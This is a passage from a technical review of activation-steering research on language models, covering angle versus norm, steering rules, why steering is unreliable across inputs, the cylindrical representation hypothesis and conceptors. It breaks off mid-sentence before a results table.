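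The optimized vectors steered toward their target values about as well as the others, even though their cosines had almost no relation to the theory. Steering toward one value with the mean-difference methods also tended to make the model favor compatible values and disfavor opposing ones, whereas the optimized vectors' effects on other values hardly followed the circle.

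## Whether a concept lies in the angle or the length

A concept score ignores an activation's length. Steering by concept score therefore assumes that length carries no information about the concept, and rotation methods also assume that changing the length does harm. In June 2026, Aparin and Gaintseva tested both assumptions on seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used TruthfulQA for truthfulness, SST-2 and IMDB for the sentiment of film reviews, and CivilComments for toxicity.

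### How much norms vary

They first measured how much norms vary within the layer three quarters of the way through each model, on text from ten sources such as news, stories and code. The table gives the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the norms divided by their mean.

| Model | Last prompt token | All prompt tokens | Generated tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 6.0% | 365% | 15.4% |
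| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 8.0% | 140% | 12.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (base) | 8.8% | 126% | 89.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 8.8% | 150% | 15.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 7.7% | 221% | 13.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 7.2% | 479% | 11.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 52.7% | 99.6% | 21.1% |

At the last prompt token, norms varied nearly seven times as much in Gemma as on average in the Llama and Qwen models. The figures for all prompt tokens are so high largely because the first token in Llama and Qwen models has an unusually large norm. Researchers call this token an attention sink because later tokens attend heavily to it.

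Aparin and Gaintseva attribute Gemma's spread to its extra normalization layers, which rescale each block's output before the model adds it to the residual stream. These layers can't be the whole explanation, because the smaller Gemma 2 2B has them too and its norms vary much less. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) measured that model's norms at the last token of TruthfulQA questions with their answers, and found that they varied by only 5% to 13% from the fourth layer on. In Gemma 2 9B, norms varied by 51% on TruthfulQA prompts. The models' size, their training or the choice of token could explain the difference.

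Because of this variation in norm, the same addition changes the concept score more for some activations than for others. Suppose the average norm is 10, the initial concept score is 0.1, and we add 5 s. If the standard deviation of the norm is 8% of the average, activations one standard deviation below and above the average norm end up with scores of 0.54 and 0.49, respectively. If it is 53%, the scores are 0.76 and 0.39.

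Activation lengths also differ between models and layers. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) did not scale its steering vectors to length one for Gemma 3, because that model's activations are so long. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which steers models from English to Chinese, recommends reporting the length of the edit divided by the length of the original activation. The same coefficient gave very different ratios in different layers and models.

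In a blog post about their study, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) conclude that activations do not lie on a sphere. This is compatible with rotation, which preserves the length of each token's activation and does not require those lengths to be equal.

### Probes on direction and on length

To locate the concept information, Aparin and Gaintseva trained three linear probes for each model and dataset: one on the raw activation, one on the activation scaled to unit norm, and one on the norm alone.

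| Dataset and model | Raw activation | Scaled to length one | Norm only |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% |
| SST-2, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 92.0% | 92.5% | 45.2% |
| TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% |
| IMDB, Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 75.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% |

Scaling changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in all 28 combinations of model and dataset. Probes that used only the norm scored between 45% and 58%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

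The raw and scaled probes match closely for Llama and Qwen, which is unsurprising because the norm varies by only 8% and dividing it out hardly changes the data. Gemma is a harder test because its norms varied a lot. Its probes still matched, although they were less accurate to begin with. The norm-only results are convincing for all the models, but a linear probe on a single number can only apply a threshold, so it would miss a concept that made activations either unusually long or unusually short. All four datasets also have just two classes, so these probes can't rule out that length encodes intensity, such as the difference between annoyance and fury.

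Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, found much the same for grammar. In Pythia 410M, a small language model, a probe identified a word's part of speech 82.3% of the time from the full activation, 81.6% from its direction alone, and 29.7% from its norm alone. Guessing would be right about 16.7% of the time.

They also tested changes in length and direction separately, either stretching or shrinking each activation or turning it in a random direction. Both edits moved the activation by the same distance. For an activation of norm 20, a distance of 5 means a 25% change in length or a turn of about 14 degrees. They applied the edit at every token in eight consecutive layers.

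Turning the vectors raised the model's loss by 3.76, which multiplies perplexity by about 43. Changing their length raised the loss by only 0.70, which about doubles perplexity, but it did more damage to subject–verb agreement. Accuracy at preferring sentences such as "The dogs run" to "The dogs runs" fell from 89.5% to 69.1% after changing the length and to 87.9% after turning. A probe on the length can therefore do badly even though the model's computation depends on the length.

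The result for loss did not hold in TinyLlama, which uses RMSNorm. There, small changes in length did about five times as much damage as changes in angle of the same size. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization matters, but one model is too little evidence for that.

### Six steering rules

Aparin and Gaintseva compared six methods of steering along the same mean-difference direction. They edited every token's activation at one layer, again at 75% of the model's depth. The methods differ in what they hold constant across tokens and in how they affect the norm.

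| Rule | Name in the study | Same for every token | Norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed addition | CAA | Coefficient | Changes |
| Rescaled addition | CAA-r | Coefficient | Restored afterwards |
| Matched addition | CAA-m | Final concept score | Changes |
| Matched rotation | S | Final concept score | Unchanged |
| Fixed-angle rotation | AS | Angle of the turn | Unchanged |
| Stretched rotation | SN | Final concept score | Multiplied by β |

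Matched addition computes the coefficient a separately for each token, using the formula from the section on additive steering. Matched rotation produces r (g s + √(1 − g²) v), where g is the target score. Aparin and Gaintseva call this rotation Spherical Steering, but it is simpler than You and colleagues' method of the same name, which uses a gate and lets the final score vary.

The study's most informative comparison is between matched addition and matched rotation, which produce activations for each token that have the same direction and differ only in length. Any difference in the model's behavior must therefore come from the length.

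Aparin and Gaintseva measured success on each dataset's task, such as the share of continuations with positive sentiment. They measured damage with 300 MMLU questions and with the ratio of the model's perplexity with steering to its perplexity without steering on 200 Wikipedia passages. That ratio can rise a little without any loss of fluency, since a model steered toward cheerful text should assign lower probability to encyclopedia text.

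### Same direction, different length

At low target scores, matched addition and matched rotation performed about equally. At high scores, their task results were similar on average, but matched rotation usually had much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy, so keeping the norm fixed made strong edits more damaging.

Stretched rotation tests the effect of length more directly. With β = 1 it is the same as matched rotation, and with β = 1.2 the activation is 20% longer but points the same way. The table gives average perplexity ratios and the task improvement in percentage points.

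| Target score | Perplexity, norm −10% | Perplexity, same norm | Perplexity, norm +10% | Perplexity, norm +20% | Task gain, same norm | Task gain, norm +20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.8 | 8.0 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 263 | 152 | 107 | 84 | 3.5 | 4.8 |

At a score of 0.7, raising the norm by 20% cut perplexity by a factor of 1.8. The averages depend heavily on the worst-affected models, such as Llama 3.1 70B, whose ratio fell from 453 to 282. But the longest activations had the lowest perplexity in every one of the 70 runs at that score, so the direction of the effect is not in doubt. (Seven models, four datasets and two folds should give 56 runs, and the study does not explain the difference.)

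The improvement has little practical use, though. If a model's normal perplexity were 10, it would rise to about 1,500 with the norm fixed and 840 with the longer activation, and the model would be useless either way. A target of 0.3 already gives most of the task gain, with perplexity at 1.7 times its normal value, and the norm hardly matters there. The longer activation is most worthwhile at a target of 0.5, where it lowers perplexity from 8.0 to 6.2 times normal and slightly increases the task gain.

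Aparin and Gaintseva conclude that the angle controls the concept and the norm controls stability, because task results at any one target score differed by at most 2.5 points across the four norms. At a score of 0.7, however, the gain more than doubled, from 2.3 points with the shortest activations to 4.8 with the longest. This may only mean that a badly damaged model also does worse on the task, but it makes the separation between angle and norm less clear than they suggest.

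The study tests one layer per model, with one random seed and two folds (two ways of splitting the data). It covers only truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity, all with mean-difference directions. The choice of layer may matter most, because at 75% depth only eight of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers remain to respond to the edit, and many steering methods work best nearer the middle.

### Why a longer activation could help

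The difference in length follows from what each method does to v, the part of the activation unrelated to the concept. Before steering, that part has length r √(1 − c²), and addition leaves it alone. To reach a target score g, it must make up a fraction √(1 − g²) of the new norm, so

new norm × √(1 − g²) = r √(1 − c²)

and therefore

new norm / r = √(1 − c²) / √(1 − g²)

Rotation keeps the norm at r, so it instead shrinks the unrelated part by the inverse of this ratio. For an activation with an initial score of zero, the changes are as follows.

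| Target score | Norm after matched addition | Unrelated part after matched rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | × 1.01 | × 0.99 |
| 0.3 | × 1.05 | × 0.95 |
| 0.5 | × 1.15 | × 0.87 |
| 0.7 | × 1.40 | × 0.71 |
| 0.9 | × 2.29 | × 0.44 |

Matched addition is therefore a stretched rotation whose β depends on the token, and at a score of 0.7 its β is about 1.4.

RMSNorm removes the length, so the next block's output is the same after either edit, but adding that output turns a longer vector less. For example, an activation with norm 10 and an initial score of zero can be steered to 0.7 by rotation, which gives 7 s + 7.1 v, or by matched addition, which gives 9.8 s + 10 v. Suppose the next block then adds an output of length 5 in a new direction, perpendicular to both s and v.

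| After the next block | Part along s | Unrelated part v | New output | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched rotation | 7.0 | 7.1 | 5 | 0.63 |
| Matched addition | 9.8 | 10.0 | 5 | 0.66 |

After addition, the unrelated part is twice as long as the new output, the same ratio as without steering if the output's length is unchanged. After rotation, it is only 1.4 times as long. The concept score also falls less after addition, so addition's lower perplexity doesn't come from the concept fading sooner.

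The same reasoning applies to every later block. Multiplying a steered activation by β has the same effect on the model's predictions as keeping its length and dividing every later output for that token by β, apart from the tiny constant in RMSNorm. *Chaos in reason* (2026) gives the derivative of RMSNorm, which shows the same effect for small changes. The part of a change that lies along the vector disappears, and the rest is scaled in inverse proportion to the vector's length.

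Aparin and Gaintseva instead suggest that the norm reflects how much information a token can hold, so a strong edit at fixed length leaves less capacity for the context. But a longer activation gives the next block no extra information, because the block's input is the same at any length. If they are right, length must affect capacity through the relative size of later outputs.

The algebra doesn't explain why making later outputs relatively smaller should help. One untested explanation is that the original content v needs to keep its usual size relative to what later blocks add. Another, also untested, is that later blocks produce worse outputs when given an activation unlike those in training, so the model does better when those outputs have less influence.

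The stretching results fit the first possibility fairly well. It predicts that the best β is the norm ratio of matched addition, which is 1.01, 1.05, 1.15 and 1.40 for the four target scores. The best β rose with the target score, from about 1.0 at a score of 0.1 to 1.2 at 0.5 and 0.7, but 1.2 was the largest value tested, so the best value could be higher. Testing values up to 2 at a score of 0.7 would help, because perplexity should stop improving near 1.4 if only the size of v matters, but might keep improving beyond that if later outputs are harmful.

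A more direct test would be to steer an activation, replace the later blocks' outputs with those from an unsteered run, and see whether length still matters. Vardhan and Teja did something similar in Pythia 410M by restoring the attention layers' original outputs. This undid 28% of the loss increase from rotating activations and 15% of the loss increase from changing their length.

The benefit of a longer activation must have a limit. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) proves that the combined output of the later layers stays bounded however large the added vector becomes. With a large enough β, the later layers would therefore have almost no effect, and the model would essentially predict the next token straight from the steered layer.

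In ordinary use, researchers regard this loss of influence as a defect. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, argue that growing norms leave the later layers of deep models underused. A block can learn to produce outputs that suit the average norm, but its input is normalized, so it can't adjust for a token whose activation is unusually long or short. They built a transformer that tracks the norm separately, so that each block turns the activation by a controlled amount whatever its length. It trained to a lower loss than standard transformers, with the largest gains in the deepest models.

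*SiameseNorm* (2026) reports that lengthening a trained model's initial embeddings from about 2 to 45 before the first block worsened its perplexity by 0.4. Longer activations are therefore not better in general, and any benefit from lengthening them during steering probably comes from offsetting damage the edit caused.

### Rescaling after a fixed addition

Fixed addition and rescaled addition also produce the same direction for every token and differ only in length. Aparin and Gaintseva report that the two methods had similar perplexity and task results at all strengths, but their blog post says that rescaling worsens the quality of the text. Both could be true if the loss of quality was small. A loss that small would still be puzzling, because restoring the norm should have made strong edits much worse if length matters so much.

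The answer may be that these edits did less damage in the first place. Aparin and Gaintseva chose each fixed coefficient so that the average concept score matched the target, but individual tokens could end up well above or below it. A fixed addition hardly turns a very long activation. If the first token has norm 500, another has norm 10, and both start with a score of zero, adding 9.8 s raises the first token's score to only 0.02 and the other's to 0.7. Matched rotation turns both by 44 degrees. Since later tokens attend so strongly to the first one, turning it that far could harm the whole text.

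This would also help explain why fixed-angle rotation had much higher perplexity than rescaled addition at high strength, even though both preserve the norm. It can't be the whole explanation, because matched addition turns the first token just as far as matched rotation does and still did less damage. Repeating the comparison with the first token left unsteered would show how much steering that token contributes.

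Whatever the cause, the result shows that how an edit is distributed across tokens can matter more than whether it preserves their norms.

### Does preserving the norm explain rotation's success?

Rotation often steers well. In Aparin and Gaintseva's comparison, matched rotation had the best task results at moderate scores, and the ungated rotation tested by You and colleagues beat addition on multiple-choice questions. But matched addition reaches the same directions without preserving the norm, and it does less damage at high scores. Rotation's advantage over ordinary addition therefore seems to come mainly from controlling each token's angle.

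Three other studies report results that favor preserving the norm, but none of them isolates its effect. *A Coin Flip Per Token* found that additive steering produced more fluent text with two safeguards than without them. One restores the norm, and the other limits the activation's component along the steering direction. The two were switched on and off together, and the limit could improve fluency by itself because it weakens strong edits.

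Wang and colleagues replaced the rotation in their safety method with a matched additive update, which they call a tangent update, and got fewer safe responses. The additive version may simply have been a weaker edit. If it moves the activation the same distance as the rotation but in a straight line, it turns the activation less. A tangent step equal to the activation's norm turns it by 45 degrees, while an arc of that length turns it by 57 degrees.

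*Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* describes a method that moves activations over a sphere in several steps, guided by examples of true and false answers. Replacing the spherical geometry with straight-line geometry lowered Llama 3.1 8B's truthful-and-informative score from 63.6% to 61.5% and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 49.5% to 15.1%. But the change also affected the gate that weakens steering on unfamiliar prompts, and removing that gate from the spherical version reduced mathematics accuracy to 0.6%. The paper attributes the loss in mathematics to the altered gate.

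### Changing the unrelated part

Aparin and Gaintseva also tested whether v should keep its direction. They steered activations to the target score at fixed norm, then turned v by a small angle δ toward another direction q, perpendicular to both s and v:

r (g s + √(1 − g²) (cos(δ) v + sin(δ) q))

This turn changes neither the norm nor the concept score. A turn of 0.2 radians (11 degrees) raised perplexity by about 22% on average, and a turn of half that size raised it by about 5%. Perplexity rose most when q was a direction along which activations naturally vary a lot, by 32% and 43% for 0.2-radian turns in opposite directions. Two edits with the same norm and the same cosine similarity to the concept can therefore raise perplexity by quite different amounts.

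They conclude that the shortest arc to the target score is also the best path in practice. The experiment supports this only for the directions they tried, which were random, came from PCA, or represented concepts from other datasets. None of these was chosen to reduce side effects. *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes a method that leaves the shortest arc where doing so should cause fewer side effects, while keeping the norm fixed and requiring the edit to have a minimum cosine similarity to the steering direction.

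## Whether one direction works for every input and every concept

An edit that works on average can fail on many individual inputs. If a steering vector raised the log-odds of the desired answer by 3 on 60% of inputs and lowered them by 1 on the other 40%, the average gain would still be 1.4. Early steering studies mostly reported such averages.

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of steering on each input separately. They applied CAA to 40 datasets of two-choice questions, most of them about a model's opinions, personality or attitude to risky behavior. For each input, they measured the log-odds of the answer that matched the behavior at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 times the steering vector, and fitted a line to the results. The slope of that line, which they call steerability, varied widely between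 inputs for every behavior. For several behaviors, the slope was negative on almost half of the inputs, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect on them.

Part of the trouble came from the answer format. Tan and colleagues had balanced the datasets so that the matching answer was equally often A or B, which should cancel the letters out of the average difference. But the vector for accepting changes to one's goals still worked better when the matching answer was B, and the one for self-awareness worked better when it was A. Vectors also tended to steer more easily toward "Yes" than toward "No". These biases explained much of the variation in some datasets but little in others.

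Tan and colleagues tested steering in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat and found that the same datasets tended to be easy or hard to steer in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.77. They conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset. That could mean that both models represent some behaviors poorly as directions, or that some datasets contain poor questions.

They also tested the vectors under new prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behavior. Steerability under the old and new prompts correlated at 0.89 in Llama and 0.69 in Qwen, but average steerability was lower under the new prompts. Vectors transferred somewhat better when the unsteered model already behaved similarly under both prompts. This is a problem because people usually steer a model to get behavior it does not normally show.

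### Two predictors of success

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied why some behaviors are easier to steer than others. Using 36 behavior datasets and Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun estimated each steering vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 questions. Adding the vector moved about a third of all answers in the wrong direction, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across behaviors.

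Braun's first predictor is directional agreement, the mean cosine similarity between the steering vector and each training pair's activation difference. A pair's difference is the activation for the matching answer minus the activation for the non-matching one, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. The mean cosine similarity is high when the differences point in similar directions.

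The thesis also compares the lengths of the differences with the length of their average, which indicates how large the cosines are. If all the differences have length L and their average is s, their mean cosine with s is exactly ‖s‖ / L. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviors and more than four times as long for the least steerable, which implies mean cosines of about 0.5 and less than 0.25. A few hundred unrelated vectors would give about 0.05, so the differences share some direction even for the least steerable behaviors.

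The second predictor is how well the two classes separate along the steering vector. Project every activation onto the vector and compute

d′ = |m₊ − m₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²) / 2)

where m₊ and m₋ are the averages of the two classes and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 4 apart and both standard deviations are 1, d′ is 4. If both distributions are bell curves, a threshold halfway between them misclassifies only 2% of the examples. With standard deviations of 4, d′ is 1 and the threshold misclassifies 31%.

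Both predictors had statistically significant rank correlations with all three of Braun's measures of success: the average change in log-odds, the share of answers that moved the wrong way, and the ranking of the datasets by steerability. The correlation with the average change is partly a result of the method, because Braun added each vector at its original length. The individual differences had similar lengths across behaviors, so behaviors with high agreement got a vector at least twice as long as those with low agreement, and so a larger edit. The correlation with the share of answers that moved the wrong way is better evidence, since a longer vector does not by itself change the direction of the effect.

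Braun attributes failure to behaviors that a single linear direction approximates badly, but low directional agreement does not establish this. Suppose that the matching answer always contributes (1, 0) to an activation, that choosing A instead of B contributes (0, 4), and that the matching answer is A half the time. Then half the differences between matching and non-matching activations are (1, 4) and half are (1, −4). Their average is (1, 0), which is the right direction, but its cosine with each difference is only 0.24. The cosine is low because the answer letter changes the activation four times as much as the behavior does, even though the behavior is perfectly linear.

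The thesis also reports results from two classifiers trained to separate the classes. The classes overlapped much less under these classifiers than along the steering vector, even for behaviors that were hard to steer. If that separation held on new activations, it would show that a better linear direction exists. But each classifier was fitted to 1,000 activations, each with 4,096 coordinates, and tested on the same activations. A classifier can nearly always separate that few points in that many dimensions, even if their labels are random.

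### Seven ways of prompting for a vector

Changing the type of training prompt did not eliminate the failures. Braun compared seven types, which combined three ingredients in every workable way: appending the answer, adding an instruction to show or avoid the behavior, and adding five worked examples. All seven raised the log-odds of the matching answer on average, and none was clearly the best. Between 29% and 43% of answers moved the wrong way, depending on the prompt type.

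For the same behavior, the cosine similarity between vectors from two prompt types ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Yet behaviors that were easy to steer with one prompt type were usually easy to steer with the others, and many of the correlations across datasets exceeded 0.8. The correlations across individual questions were much more mixed, and some were negative. So two vectors can have the same average effect while succeeding on different questions.

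Braun concludes that how the model represents a behavior limits how reliably it can be steered, and that better training data cannot remove that limit. But the seven types of training data are a narrow sample, because they all used the same questions and answer format. A flaw in the questions would affect every vector. Braun also tested every vector on plain prompts, which may have favored vectors built from similar prompts.

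The comparison also shows that closer directional agreement does not always predict better steering. Adding instructions made the training differences align much more closely, but the vectors steered no better. Every positive example contained the same instruction and every negative example contained its opposite, so the differences probably aligned because they captured the instructions. Agreement may help to compare behaviors under one type of prompt, but a researcher who chose prompts to maximize it could get a very consistent vector for something other than the intended behavior.

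### A study that found no relationship

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found that separation did not predict success. They steered Llama 3.1 8B toward 50 behaviors, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and impersonations of famous people. Another language model scored how strongly each reply showed the behavior. The correlation between separation and this score was −0.045. With only 50 behaviors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so the result rules out a strong relationship but not a weak one.

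The conflict with Braun's result is smaller than it appears, because the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak used the size of the difference between the two averages without dividing it by the spread. In the example above, their measure would be 4 in both cases, whereas d′ falls from 4 to 1. They also describe the measure once as a difference in activations and once as a difference in trait scores, which makes the result harder to interpret. They judged success by the final score rather than the change that steering caused, so a useless vector could score well on a trait that the model already shows.

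Later work supports the spread-adjusted version. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) tested measures of directional alignment, ratios of the difference between class means to the variance within each class, and measures of the shape of the activation clouds. Simple measures of separability correlated consistently with steerability across model families, even after controlling for major confounders.

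Separability does not show whether the model uses the direction to produce its output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) scores concepts by linear accessibility, which is high when a concept's representation is aligned with the model's output. The score's peak across layers predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. Some concepts were present in the activations but not aligned with the output, and steering them had no effect. Scores from a small Qwen model also predicted steering effects in Llama 8B, with a correlation of 0.85, so researchers could screen concepts on a small model before steering a larger one.

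### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

*The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps the assumption that every concept has a fixed direction, and attributes unreliable steering to overlap between those directions.

Their starting point is a counterexample. Three concepts that can vary independently, such as the signs of the x, y and z coordinates of a point, fit along three perpendicular axes in three dimensions. In two dimensions, at most two directions can be perpendicular, whatever inner product a researcher chooses. Suppose the model spaces its three directions evenly in the plane:

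a₁ = (1, 0), a₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), a₃ = (−0.5, −0.87)

Adding a₁ to an activation raises its component along a₁ by 1 and lowers its components along a₂ and a₃ by 0.5 each, so steering one concept also disturbs the other two.

A language model probably represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so some of their directions must overlap. The overlap can be small, because a space with thousands of dimensions has room for many more nearly perpendicular directions than it has dimensions. Whether overlap causes steering to fail depends on which concepts overlap and how strongly they are active, so it can't be determined from geometry alone.

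Gao and colleagues next consider a single input. Let r be its current representation and r_c the representation of a fluent answer that expresses the target concept. The difference r_c − r is the ideal edit for that input, and they call its direction the axis. They assume the difference is a sum of contributions from several concepts. For example, if the target concept contributes (3, 1) and a second concept contributes (1, −1), the sum is (4, 0). The axis then lies along the first coordinate, and the parts perpendicular to it, 1 and −1, cancel.

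A steering vector estimated from other inputs will usually point slightly off this axis. For example, the vectors (4, 0.5) and (4, −0.5) both have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with the axis, but the first leans toward the target concept and the second toward the other one. According to the hypothesis, the first will bring out the target concept sooner. A real model has many perpendicular directions, so Gao and colleagues summarize them with a plane. One of its two directions is the perpendicular part of the target concept, and the other is the main direction of variation among the rest. Some sectors of this plane help the edit and others hinder it. The axis and the plane make up the cylinder that the hypothesis is named after, and each input has its own cylinder.

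### What the theorems allow

Gao and colleagues argue that knowing the axis lets a researcher predict how far a steering vector extends into the plane, but not whether it is in a helpful sector.

No rule that uses only the axis and the steering vector can be right for every mixture of concepts, because different mixtures can produce the same axis. In the two-dimensional example, a₁ alone and 2a₁ + a₂ + a₃ both give (1, 0). The second mixture also changes the other two concepts, so the same sideways error can have a different effect.

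This result is narrower than the claim that steering is unpredictable. A rule could still be right most of the time if some mixtures are much more common than others. It could also use information the theorem leaves out, such as the input's own activation.

The positive claim is weaker than it sounds because the observable quantity is the length of everything perpendicular to the axis, and only part of that affects the concept. The proof shows that the directions in which the total perpendicular length and the size of the relevant part grow fastest never oppose each other, but the two don't always rise together. For example, if only the first of two perpendicular coordinates matters, changing the perpendicular part from (3, 0) to (0, 4) increases its length from 3 to 4 but reduces the relevant part from 3 to 0. The axis is also hard to find in practice, because doing so requires an answer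 that already expresses the concept.

### Tests on 100 concepts

Gao and colleagues experimented on Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B Chat, with a later check on Qwen2.5 14B. They took 100 concepts about text, code and mathematics from the larger AxBench benchmark and estimated a steering vector for each from up to 100 pairs of answers. A language model labeled each steered answer as normal, related to the concept, or corrupted. Its labels matched a human annotator's on 94% of 102 answers.

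In the first test, they found the axis for each test question and gradually shrank the part of the steering vector perpendicular to it. When they kept more of that part, both the concept and corrupted text appeared at lower steering strengths. The hypothesis predicts both effects, but so does the much simpler explanation that keeping more of the perpendicular part makes the whole edit larger. If the vector's cosine with the axis is 0.5, removing the perpendicular part halves the vector's length. Comparing edits of equal length would have been a fairer test.

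The second test was a search for a formula that predicts a concept's steerability from the angle between the steering vector and the axis. Across the exponents tried in the formula, the correlation had a single clear peak, as the hypothesis predicts. This is only modest support for the hypothesis, because a search over exponents can also find a peak for other smooth relationships.

The third test asked whether inputs with similar axes respond similarly to the same steering vector. For each pair of questions, Gao and colleagues compared the cosine similarity of the two axes with the difference between the steering strengths at which the concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.034 and not statistically significant. This fits the claim that helpful sectors cannot be determined from the axis, but noise in those strengths would also give a correlation near zero.

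They also looked for the sectors directly by optimizing, for each input, steering vectors of 20 different lengths to produce a target answer. They then used PCA on the results to define an axis and a plane, and measured the model's loss at many points around them. On the same question, "C/C++ syntax" and "HTML/CSS attributes" had differently shaped sectors. In one case, the concept vanished from answers in the bad sector as the edit grew stronger, but in another, a strong enough edit produced the concept everywhere.

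A control with random directions suggests that the sectors are real, but their effect was small. Going around the axis changed the average loss by 0.51 with the optimized directions and by 0.07 with random ones. Moving along the axis changed it by 6.05, about 12 times as much as going around it with the optimized directions, although averaging over points close to the axis understates the effect of the sectors. Three directions account for 95% of the variation among the 20 optimized vectors, but this is less informative because the vectors all started on the same line at different lengths, so one direction was bound to dominate.

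### Bad estimate, overlap or a curve

Gao and colleagues reinterpret Braun's predictors. They take directional agreement as a sign that the axes of different inputs line up, and separability as a measure of strength along the axis that gives no information about sectors. They therefore expect directional agreement to be the better predictor. They cite Bas and Novak's null result in support, but this is weak evidence because Bas and Novak measured a different kind of separation.

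Neither account isolates the cause of failure. A steering vector may fail because researchers estimated the wrong direction, because the right direction overlaps with other concepts, or because the model represents the concept along a curve, as it can with the days of the week. All three can produce training differences that point in different directions and classes that are hard to separate.

Random error in the estimate is the easiest to rule out. In Braun's data, vectors from 150 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.95 with vectors from 500 pairs for most behaviors, so more pairs of the same kind would barely change them. More pairs would not remove a systematic error, such as the vector partly encoding the answer format. To test for one, a researcher could optimize a single vector to produce the behavior on many inputs, then try it on new inputs with a different format. If that vector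 works on nearly all of them, a good shared direction exists and the average difference missed it.

If each input needed its own vector, the next step would be to find out what the best vector depends on. If the cause is overlap, the best vector should change with the other concepts present, such as the topic or language of the prompt, even when the target concept starts at the same level. If the cause is a curve, the best vector should change with the target concept's starting level, even when everything else stays the same. An experiment could vary the other concepts and the starting level separately. Sarfati and colleagues came close to testing the effect of the starting level when they found that the probe direction for the mean of a list of numbers turned steadily as the mean increased. The 36 behavior datasets cannot show whether a direction turns in this way, because they contain only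 two answers per question and no intermediate levels.

### Steering compared with prompting

Steering may be the wrong method for some behaviors, even with a perfect direction. Bas and Novak also compared steering with telling Llama 3.1 8B to adopt the behavior. The table gives average scores out of 100 for how strongly the replies showed it.

| Type of behavior | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
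| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but cannot supply the knowledge needed to imitate a particular person. Steered answers were also much less relevant to the question than prompted ones (44.0 on average, against about 80) and much less coherent (49.3, against about 88). Some of the failures on public figures may therefore come from edits that were too strong. The behaviors were clearest at moderate coefficients and faded at higher ones, while relevance and coherence fell across the whole range as the coefficient increased.

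Steering looked less effective in AxBench, the 2025 benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues from which Gao and colleagues took their concepts. Across 500 concepts in Gemma 2 models, prompting controlled the output best, followed by fine-tuning, and sparse autoencoders did worse than simple baselines. Good results on a few popular concepts, such as sentiment, are therefore a poor guide to how well steering will work on an arbitrary concept.

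### Replacing the direction with a subspace

If a concept needs more than one direction, an edit could act on several at once. Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Conceptors for Semantic Steering*, do this with a matrix called a conceptor, which Jaeger originally developed for recurrent neural networks. They collect activations from 100 pairs of sentences, such as positive and negative ones for sentiment, and pool both groups. Let R be the average of the products x xᵀ over all these activations. The conceptor is

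C = R (R + α⁻² I)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix and α sets how much the conceptor lets through. Along each principal direction of R, it multiplies an activation by a gate between 0 and 1:

γ = σ / (σ + α⁻²)

Here σ is the average squared component of the training activations along that direction. With α = 1, directions with σ = 9, 1 and 0.1 get gates of 0.90, 0.50 and 0.09. The activation (1, 2, 2) becomes (0.90, 1.00, 0.18). The edit can either use this result in place of the activation, multiplied by a strength β, or blend the two:

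(1 − β) x + β C x

With β = 0.5, the blend is (0.95, 1.50, 1.09). The matrix is the same for every input, but the change it makes depends on the activation, whereas additive steering adds the same vector to every activation.

A conceptor pools both ends of a concept, so it cannot steer a model toward a chosen end. A sentiment conceptor preserves whatever varies with sentiment, positive or negative, and weakens the rest. On multiple-choice questions about politics, for example, Gemma 2 2B already gave the left-leaning answer an average probability of 0.64, and the political conceptor raised it to 0.80. The conceptor is useful for making a model more opinionated, but not for moving it to the right. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues argue that a conceptor can achieve anything additive steering can, because its subspace contains nearly all of the mean-difference direction. This does not follow,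 because a conceptor scales the components an activation already has, while additive steering can add a new one.

A conceptor may also preserve much more than the concept. At α = 10, the gates for the Gemma models added up to between 196 and 199, and the maximum for 200 training sentences is 200. The conceptor so kept almost all of the space those sentences span, including their topics and phrasing.

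The main results are win ratios, the share of prompts on which the steered text scored higher than the unsteered text on the target concept. These are the results on 500 new prompts:

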